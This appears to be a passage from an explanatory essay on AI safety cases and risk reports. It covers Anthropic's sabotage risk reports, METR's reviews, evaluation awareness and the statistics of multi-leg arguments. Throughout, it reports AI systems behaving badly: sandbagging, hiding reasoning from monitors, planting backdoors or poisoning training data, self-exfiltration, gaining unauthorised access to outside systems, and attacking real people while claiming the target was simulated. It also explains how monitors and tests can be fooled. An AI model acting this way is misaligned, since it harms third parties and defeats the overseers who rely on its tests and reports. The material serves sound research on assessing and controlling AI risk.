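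A better reply is that writing a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk. To support the claim that a monitor would catch agent A hiding a security flaw, the company has to find out what the monitor misses. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the framework with four types of argument, reports learning about AI risk this way. The work drew Clymer's attention to problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. BlackBerry QNX's search for exceptions had a similar effect. Yet Clymer prefers risk reports for near-term policy, because safety cases take more work and have a reputation for burdensome regulation.

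Greenblatt's position is less opposed to safety cases than the title suggests. Greenblatt thinks companies should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and that they could include a safety case in a risk report for others to criticise. Even if most attempts would fail, as forecast, they can still be useful, because a company that fails to support a claim about agent A learns something about that agent. The likelihood of failure is a reason to make sure companies publish their failed attempts.

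### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which had been its most capable model when drafting began. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but "not completely negligible". It called such actions sabotage and left out harm in which malicious people are central. The report was practice, since Opus 4 had not reached the level of capability at which Anthropic's safety framework would have required such an argument.

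Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how the team worked, after giving up a plan for three separate arguments about capability, alignment and control:

1. It listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Each pathway is named after the first critical thing the model would do, not the disaster that might follow.
2. It gathered the evidence that Anthropic had about the model and its safeguards, and wrote a few dozen small claims about what that evidence showed.
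3. For each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages on how those claims combined into an argument that the risk was low.

In two of the pathways, the model damages safety research, either by quietly working below its ability or by targeted sabotage. In two others, it helps future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could also leak secrets to harm its developer, copy itself outside the company, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside it. In the last two pathways, it sabotages research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

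Many of the small claims support one of three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that require more than tens of minutes of work on its own. Anthropic cites its errors in long tests, and everyday mistakes such as getting two-digit sums wrong or calling functions that don't exist.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
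- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare circumstances.

Anthropic supported the second claim partly with three tests. In SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In the second test, it had to do machine learning research deliberately badly. It usually either revealed what it was doing or did adequate work. In the third, it had to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely badly under the conditions most like real monitoring, but somewhat better when monitored and unmonitored data looked obviously different. Anthropic wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in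 any of these tests.

After each general claim, Anthropic asked whether the model could have distorted the evidence by deceiving its testers. For example, it thought Opus 4 had little reason to fake unreliability, because unreliability made the company use it less and give it less access. These passages serve the same purpose as undercutting defeaters but don't use the notation.

For each pathway, Anthropic then rated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond, and anything specific to the pathway. The reassurance was strong where the model would have to carry out a long plan in secret and weaker where a single action would be enough. A leak needs only one action, so it was the pathway Anthropic could least rule out, though Anthropic also considered it the least directly connected to catastrophe. A single overall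 rating would have hidden these differences between pathways.

The method is evidence-led mainly in its second step. The team listed the pathways first, and that list determined which evidence they looked for. The final step, from nine low risks to a low total, is an ordinary decomposition, and it needs the side-claim that the pathways cover sabotage well enough. Bowman says the team kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that it did.

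### Why Anthropic avoided the name "safety case"

Bowman says that in other fields a safety case tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failures, which AI safety doesn't have. This caution about the term is partly modesty, since engineers also write safety cases for new software that has no such record, and Bowman still uses the term in the talk's title.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a more important reason to avoid the term "safety case". The term might suggest that Anthropic was arguing it had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, when it was only describing the level it saw. The team could not agree on a probability because it didn't understand the pathways well enough.

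The change of name from "safety case" to "risk report" therefore removes part of the argument. Whoever writes a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, and can fail to do so. A risk report can be good whatever it concludes, so someone other than its writer has to say what level of risk would be too high.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

Anthropic asked two groups to criticise the pilot report: an internal team that had not written it and the outside evaluator METR. Both agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each claim separately for its reasoning, its evidence and whether METR agreed. METR saw the unredacted report and received answers to follow-up questions. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about each of the nine pathways, and also the side-claim that low risk on all of them meant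 low sabotage risk overall.

It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning and had no lasting dangerous goals. It raised nine minor issues and three significant ones:

- Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without ever reasoning about it in words. Anthropic had argued that the model would struggle to plan a deception silently. METR replied that concealment might need no plan, because training could have made it a habit.
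- Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, might have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic thought. Recognising a test may be too simple a task to leave any trace in written reasoning.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some pathways, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. If the company took no precautions, a current model might manage either.

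The first issue depended on whether Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions, because a model trained this way may learn to leave them out and keep the intentions. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that it had not done this. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models.

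This is the clearest benefit of the review, and it came from questioning an assumption, much as a reviewer does with a defeater. METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had done only one interview when it published.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because Opus 4 had very limited abilities and resembled familiar earlier models. Neither reason helps much in assessing a more capable model.

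The next report, published in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and included unfavourable findings. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. It also seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

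In March 2026 METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

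That record is evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model. It is also much more informative about some pathways than others. A few weeks of public use might reveal that a model openly attacks its users' systems, but would probably not reveal a backdoor meant for a future model.

METR's May 2026 review was harsher. It concerned a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that a model could automate research and development in some field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It added that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had considered only full automation, although a model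 could greatly speed up AI research before it replaced anyone.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that, based on it alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating only because of what people had learned since, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats this judgement after Anthropic prepared changes to the text.

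METR agreed with Anthropic's ratings in all three reviews, but that fact alone is misleading, because a reviewer can agree with a rating without agreeing that the report supports it. For a company deciding whether to use agent A, the reviewer's judgement of whether the report supports the rating matters more, because the company won't have the later evidence when it decides.

### The August 2026 report

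Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* organised its argument about sabotage around expectations based on earlier models and the findings of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* has eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and looks much more like a top-down safety case. It mainly covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

The argument about misalignment begins by dividing the total expected harm, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains in a walk-through of the report:

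total = covered + uncovered + engineered

Covered risk arises without anyone intending it and follows one of eight listed pathways. Uncovered risk also arises naturally but follows some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from a model that someone has deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic then divides covered risk into three kinds:

- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists;
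- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

It treats the risk from each kind as a product:

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

These equations are true by definition, so the argument depends on the evidence for each factor. Most of that evidence depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model can't hide misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

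An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and Anthropic would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. The product is 0.3% of the harm that such misalignment could do. If Claim 1 is false, both factors are worse, say 10% and 90%, and the product is 9%. With 90% confidence in Claim 1, the expected figure is

(0.9 × 0.3%) + (0.1 × 9%) = 1.17%

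That is nearly four times the figure for a reader who simply accepts Claim 1, and about three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. Better evidence about covert capabilities would therefore achieve more than work on the individual factors.

Anthropic made some allowance for this uncertainty. Its claims implied that the risk they covered was very low, but it rated the risk "low" rather than very low. It listed ways it might be wrong, including stronger covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow and more evaluation awareness than it had detected. It also published Claude's own review of the assessment.

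METR reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

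Evaluation awareness has become more common. In November 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the LessWrong user cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% is therefore a reason to trust the alignment tests less, but it doesn't show how much less. If the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, even a much higher figure would barely weaken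 the safety argument.

### Evidence that the company did not know it had

An author who starts from the evidence can use only what the company has found. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI agent had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found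 no other case as serious.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic's February report on that model and METR's March review. It happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about weeks of public use without a major incident. But Anthropic had the record of a serious event for about seven months without knowing it. Agent A's company could also have an undiscovered serious event in its two million logs.

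Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap. Anthropic had based its earlier rating, from February, on a safeguard that was partly missing.

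The same post points out that the best task-based tests of automated research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from the next. A company that keeps reporting such scores has plenty of evidence, but almost none of it bears on the question that matters.

Someone working top-down could make all these mistakes too, but after writing a claim such as "classifiers check every conversation", they have to look for evidence of it and may notice that there is none. Someone who starts from existing results isn't prompted to make that search. Anthropic's method partly corrects for this, because each pathway raises questions that the existing evidence may not answer.

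### Who decides what risk is acceptable, and when

A risk report without a fixed standard avoids false claims of success, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. If the authors rate the risk "very low" and the company then releases the model, "very low" has served as the standard, although nobody defined it beforehand.

Anthropic can change the thresholds in its safety framework. Its August report lists new definitions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and assesses models against them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts some changes, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid strict rules. But Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will reword the threshold or find some other way around it, and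 wants companies to make real sacrifices before they do so.

Anthropic disclosed the changes, so readers can compare the old wording with the new. But they can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have changed the wording if the models had been further from the threshold. METR's finding about the early warning threshold shows that this was a reasonable question.

### Whether the pathways are representative

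In the August report, Anthropic defends its list of pathways in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the defence as the company having thought hard and listed the best pathways it could come up with. That is a reason to take the list seriously, but it gives no evidence about pathways nobody thought of.

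Mowshowitz rejects the claim with a comparison from machine learning. Developers test a trained model on examples they kept out of training, because success on the training examples might not carry over to new ones. A company that designs its defences around eight pathways and then finds that they stop those eight has only the equivalent of training results. A fairer test would be to have outsiders write new pathways after the defences are in place and see whether the defences stop those too. If agent A's company did this and several of the new pathways got through, it would know that its list was not representative.

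Anthropic's pathways concern models that do damage on purpose, so the list already fits one recent event badly. Mowshowitz points to a failure at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Most of the harm, including harm to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect of models pursuing something else.

The list has also become shorter. The August report omits leaks that sabotage the developer, the pathway that Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. Dropping it may be justified, because it was also the furthest from catastrophe, but readers need the reason for such a change as much as the list itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February report, suggests a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two on why the company left each one out. This would stop the company from dropping known risks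 without explanation, though it would not reveal unknown ones.

### What Anthropic gained from assessing a real deployment

Anthropic's staff had worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years before the pilot, including detailed ones for hypothetical models. Bowman says that a real deployment changed their focus dramatically. Most of the work was finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, how quickly anyone would respond and what would happen automatically. This meant talking to hundreds of people, and the pilot took about six months.

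The team found, for example, that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. It also found that an interpretability method (a way of examining a model's internal workings) that it had not been prioritising could make part of the argument much stronger. Nobody could have learned about the file permissions problem from a template, because it was specific to Anthropic's own computers. Six months is a long time, though, when developers release new models so often. Anthropic published its assessment of Opus 4 about five months after releasing the model, and Bowman hoped to be much faster in future.

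The reports have also led Anthropic to disclose facts it could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz now says he was wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic volunteered alarming facts in the August report. These include the unreleased Model 2, agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training in which graders could see the models' written reasoning. A company trying to establish a fixed top claim would have had more reason to leave such facts out. But these are one company's voluntary disclosures, and nobody outside the company can tell what it omitted.

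An outside organisation can reduce that problem by writing the report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR doesn't sell the models, so it has less reason to favour a reassuring reading. It still depends on the companies to take part and to know what is in their own records.

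## Arguments with several independent legs

Before Anthropic organised its pilot report around pathways, it planned to make three separate arguments that Claude Opus 4 would not cause a catastrophe. If one proved wrong, the other two might still hold. Together they would have formed a multi-leg argument, in which each leg supports the same claim without relying on the others. A portfolio is a collection of such arguments.

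Multi-leg arguments are easy to confuse with redundant safeguards, which make the system itself safer. If agent A's company has a second engineer read every change, harmful code is less likely to reach customers. If it instead runs a second kind of test, agent A is as dangerous as before, and only the company's confidence changes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diversity and defence in depth as ways to build a system so that it is less likely to fail. A company can write one leg about its safeguards, but a single argument covering three safeguards is still one leg.

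### How correlation limits the benefit

Suppose that either of two legs would be enough to establish a claim if it were right, and that each has a probability *p* of being wrong. The claim can then be false only if both legs are wrong. If their errors have correlation *r*, the probability of this is

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*² is the probability for independent errors. The other term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors occur together than they would by chance. For *p* = 5%, the results are:

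| Correlation | Both legs wrong | Chance that one leg is wrong if the other is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two legs nearly triples the chance that both are wrong, compared with independent legs. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second leg only halves the doubt left by a single leg.

Few people have an intuition for the correlation between two arguments. The last column, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), is easier to estimate, because a reviewer can imagine learning that one leg was wrong and ask how much they would still trust the other.

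### Bloomfield and Littlewood on doubtful assumptions

Industries used multi-leg arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence they add. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) began to develop one in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, and published a later version as *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They found that authors built the legs in quite different ways:

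- One leg is a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, and the other is statistical testing.
- One leg concerns how well the developers worked, and the other examines the finished product. The safety case for the British nuclear plant Sizewell B used this approach for the software that shuts down the reactor.
- One leg is long and detailed, and the other is a simple argument that covers its worst weaknesses.
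- Two teams examine the same evidence without communicating.

The last approach protects against a reviewer's mistake but not against misleading evidence. If agent A failed its hacking tests on purpose, two teams reading the same results would both be misled.

Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt about evidence from doubt about assumptions. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure of that, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests would reduce the doubt about the failure rate, but not the doubt about whether the tests are realistic.

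An additional leg can help because it rests on different assumptions. Let *a* be the doubt that remains about a claim when a leg's assumptions are true, and *p* the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, the doubt from one leg is

*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*

With *a* and *p* both at 10%, the doubt is 19%, so the leg gives 81% confidence. Now add a similar leg, and let *q* be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one, the doubt is

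*a*(1 − *q*) + *q*

If the assumptions are independent, *q* is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If *q* is 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *q* is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.

These results are sensitive to how confident the assessor would be in the claim if both legs' assumptions held. If the claim were certain to be true in that case, then, assuming independence, confidence would be 97.2% instead of 89.1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

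Bloomfield and Littlewood also think it is rarely believable that the legs are independent. If an assessor discovers that the tests did not resemble real use, then people understand the system less well than they thought, and the assessor should worry about the specification too. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study that found physicists were overconfident for more than a century about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, despite repeated experiments and peer review.

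In theory, two legs can be less likely to fail together than if they were independent, because an author who knows the weaknesses of one leg can design the other to avoid them. But Bloomfield and Littlewood think the second leg will probably need more or stronger evidence, because it has to assume less.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that an argument with two legs can support a claim less strongly than the better leg does alone. In this respect arguments differ from redundant safeguards. If either of two safeguards is enough to prevent an accident, and they don't interfere with each other, the pair is at least as reliable as the better one.

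They built a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with a probability table for each quantity. The claim is that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a proof that the program matches its specification, and the other is a long series of tests without a failure. The specification could be wrong, and so could the "oracle", which decides whether each test result is correct. The legs are connected because a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely.

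In one plausible example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a useful reduction, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

In another example, the extra leg does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| The proof succeeds | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Either result is good news by itself. But once the tests have succeeded, adding the proof makes the doubt almost 90 times as large.

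The assessor in this example initially gives the specification a 0.034% chance of being wrong. The assessor also thinks that perfect programs are rare and that a proof against a correct specification would expose nearly any fault, so a program would pass such a proof less than 1% of the time. Against a wrong specification, Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every program passes. A successful proof is then about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is right, so the proof alone raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.034% to 3.9%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too and would have missed any failures in the tests, so the successful proof weakens the evidence from the tests.

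Favorable evidence from a single leg can lower confidence in the same way. If the assessor starts with different beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. They did not find a case in which adding tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, although in one example 19,921 successful tests raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points. The examples do show that, to combine two legs, an assessor has to know how strong each one is and also model what connects them. There is no standard procedure for that modelling.

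The effect is easier to imagine with AI. Suppose that agent A has failed a set of hacking tests, and that it then behaves perfectly in 1,000 scenarios designed to tempt it. A well-meaning but imperfect agent might have a 5% chance of a perfect record, while one that recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour might have a 90% chance. If the company initially thought there was a 2% chance that agent A was of this kind, it should now think there is a 27% chance:

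(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

An agent that adjusts its behaviour in tests might also have failed the hacking tests on purpose. The perfect record therefore weakens the argument that agent A can't hack, and a few minor slips would have been more reassuring. These numbers are invented, but there is real disagreement over the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

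### Why Assurance 2.0 joins legs with "and"

Assurance 2.0 normally requires a safety case's author to join alternative legs with "and" rather than "or", so the author has to complete both even if either would be enough to support the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues object that with "or", the author could finish leg 1, leave leg 2 empty and still establish the claim, which would defeat the purpose of having alternatives.

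They also reject "or" for redundant equipment. Suppose a system is safe as long as subsystem A or subsystem B works. Using "or" would let an author show only that the system is safe when A works, even though nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working. The argument has to cover A working alone, B working alone, and both working together, because they might interfere with each other.

They do allow "or" in a template that several systems will share. A template about electric lights, for example, might let the author show that a bulb will last either because it is an LED or because its label guarantees a long enough life. Only one branch will apply to any particular light. "Or" is also appropriate in a negative argument, because any one of several faults may be enough to make a system unsafe.

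When legs are joined with "and", an open doubt about one leg leaves the top claim unsupported, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the other. Diversity also doesn't raise confidence under the method's default calculation, which adds the doubts. Two legs with 5% doubt each add up to 10%, whereas either leg alone would leave only 5%.

The 10% is an upper limit on the chance that *at least one* leg is wrong, but a company deciding whether to use agent A wants to know the chance that *both* are wrong, which can't exceed 5%. Users of the method's software can replace the default figure with their own judgement, but they then have to justify a claim about how the legs depend on each other. That seems reasonable, since the formula for two legs shows how much the result depends on that claim.

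### Anthropic's three pillars

Anthropic's planned legs, which it called pillars, resemble the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in Clymer and colleagues' framework. The company would have argued that the model was not smart enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to and probably never would, and that Anthropic would notice an attempt and intervene in time. Bowman describes the evidence for the three as largely independent, but says that none was strong enough for current models:

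- On capability, Bowman considers the argument increasingly dubious for simple forms of sabotage. If nobody is monitoring a model or trying to stop it, it can already do "a lot of quite scary things".
- On alignment, the argument almost works. Bowman is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but can't rule out that something unusual in a conversation occasionally throws a model off its normal persona and gives it a chance to do damage.
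- On control, Bowman thinks that developers know what a good argument would require, but that neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer has all the necessary infrastructure. Privacy and response times still involve difficult compromises.

These objections apply to each pillar separately, and weak legs can still be useful together. If three independent legs each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8%. But the gaps Bowman describes can occur together. A strange prompt may throw a model off its persona when nobody is watching, and the sabotage required may be simple enough for the model to carry out. Anthropic dealt with this by examining one pathway at a time.

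Anthropic still uses some of this multi-leg reasoning in its later work. In the August 2026 report, it claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four more weakly worded subclaims. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. For each of two arguments about training, it rates such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

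Several weak reasons can justify a stronger conclusion. For example, suppose that experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance of this kind of misalignment, that the alignment assessment would miss it 20% of the time, and that a model without it would always pass. After a clean assessment, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If the model recognises the assessment, however, the miss rate might be 80%, and the chance would fall only to 8.2%. Experience with earlier models may not help correct this error, because people learned much of what they know about those models from similar assessments.

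### Models that recognise tests

A common cause is a single fact that would defeat several legs at once. Suppose that each of three legs has a 5% chance of being wrong, including a 1% chance of something that defeats them all. The chance that all three are wrong is then slightly over 1%, about 80 times the 0.0125% it would be if the legs were independent. Adding a fourth leg with the same weakness would still leave about a 1% chance that all of them are wrong.

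The most important common cause of failure for AI is evaluation awareness. As IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, a model that recognises tests can deliberately underperform (sandbag), and can also appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens both the capability leg and the alignment leg.

There is now a lot of evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) places models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, and examines separately whether they tend to make this distinction and whether they can. In sabotage tests that included Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI found that every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use when asked.

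Models also consider whether they are being tested without being asked. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports on its pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

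Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model is more relevant to a safety argument than the 96%, because it counts only conversations in which awareness of a test affected a choice. The 96% doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in that share of cases. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this and allows the model to notice tests and mention them.

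But invariance is hard to show for a model that nearly always suspects a test. A model like Mythos 5.2 would consider the possibility in about 96 of 100 runs, leaving only about four for comparison, and those four might be unusual in other ways. Researchers can instead try steering, which means changing the model's internal activity so that it stops treating the situation as a test. Apollo Research (2026) mentions that testers used steering on Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed.

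A company can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always makes a model look better. In July 2026, during an AI Security Institute cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a test may therefore have been as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing is real.

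A loss of readable reasoning could also weaken all three of Anthropic's pillars, because testers read a model's written reasoning to check whether it tried its best on a capability test and to look for bad intentions, and monitors read it to catch misbehaviour in use. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that behaved as if it knew it was in a test, although its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

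*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. A control leg that depends on a monitor is therefore weaker than it was, for some of the same reasons as the other two legs.

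### Evidence that fails for different reasons

To choose legs that are unlikely to fail together, agent A's company has to know how each kind of evidence could mislead it:

| Evidence | How it could mislead | If agent A recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on capability tests | Poor prompts or tools, or deliberate failure | It may be hiding an ability |
| Behaviour in set-up scenarios | Unrealistic scenarios, or good behaviour only when watched | It may behave better or worse than in real use |
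| Written reasoning | The agent leaves things out | The reasoning may reveal this, but need not |
| Readings of the model's internal state | The method misses or misreads something | The readings may reveal awareness that the agent never writes down |
| Logs of real use | Harm that nobody noticed, or a rare opportunity that has not yet come up | The logs still record what happened, but the agent may have thought that real use was a test |
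| Limits on network access | A connection or software fault that nobody knew about | The limits stay the same |

Tests of capability and tests of behaviour share a weakness, so they are not two independent legs. A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal what its work conceals. In sabotage tests, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already been reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and actions disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI uses this measure to find models that reason about sabotage but present their work as harmless. A reviewer who read only the work would have missed the mismatch. Written reasoning will reveal less if models write down less of what they are thinking.

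Readings of the model's internal state are a better complement to behaviour tests, because the model may be less able to control its internal activity than its words. This is an advantage only if the method works on that model. If researchers have validated the method only by checking that it agrees with behaviour tests, it will repeat those tests' errors.

Limits on network access depend least on agent A's goals or knowledge, but they are not fully independent of the capability leg, because an agent that has hidden its hacking ability is also more likely to get around them. The company can estimate the connection by assuming that agent A failed its hacking tests on purpose. It might then give the behaviour tests only an even chance of being right, but still be about 85% sure that the network limits would hold. If each leg has a 5% chance of being wrong by itself, the chance that both legs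 are wrong is 2.5% for capability and behaviour, and about 0.7% for capability and network limits.

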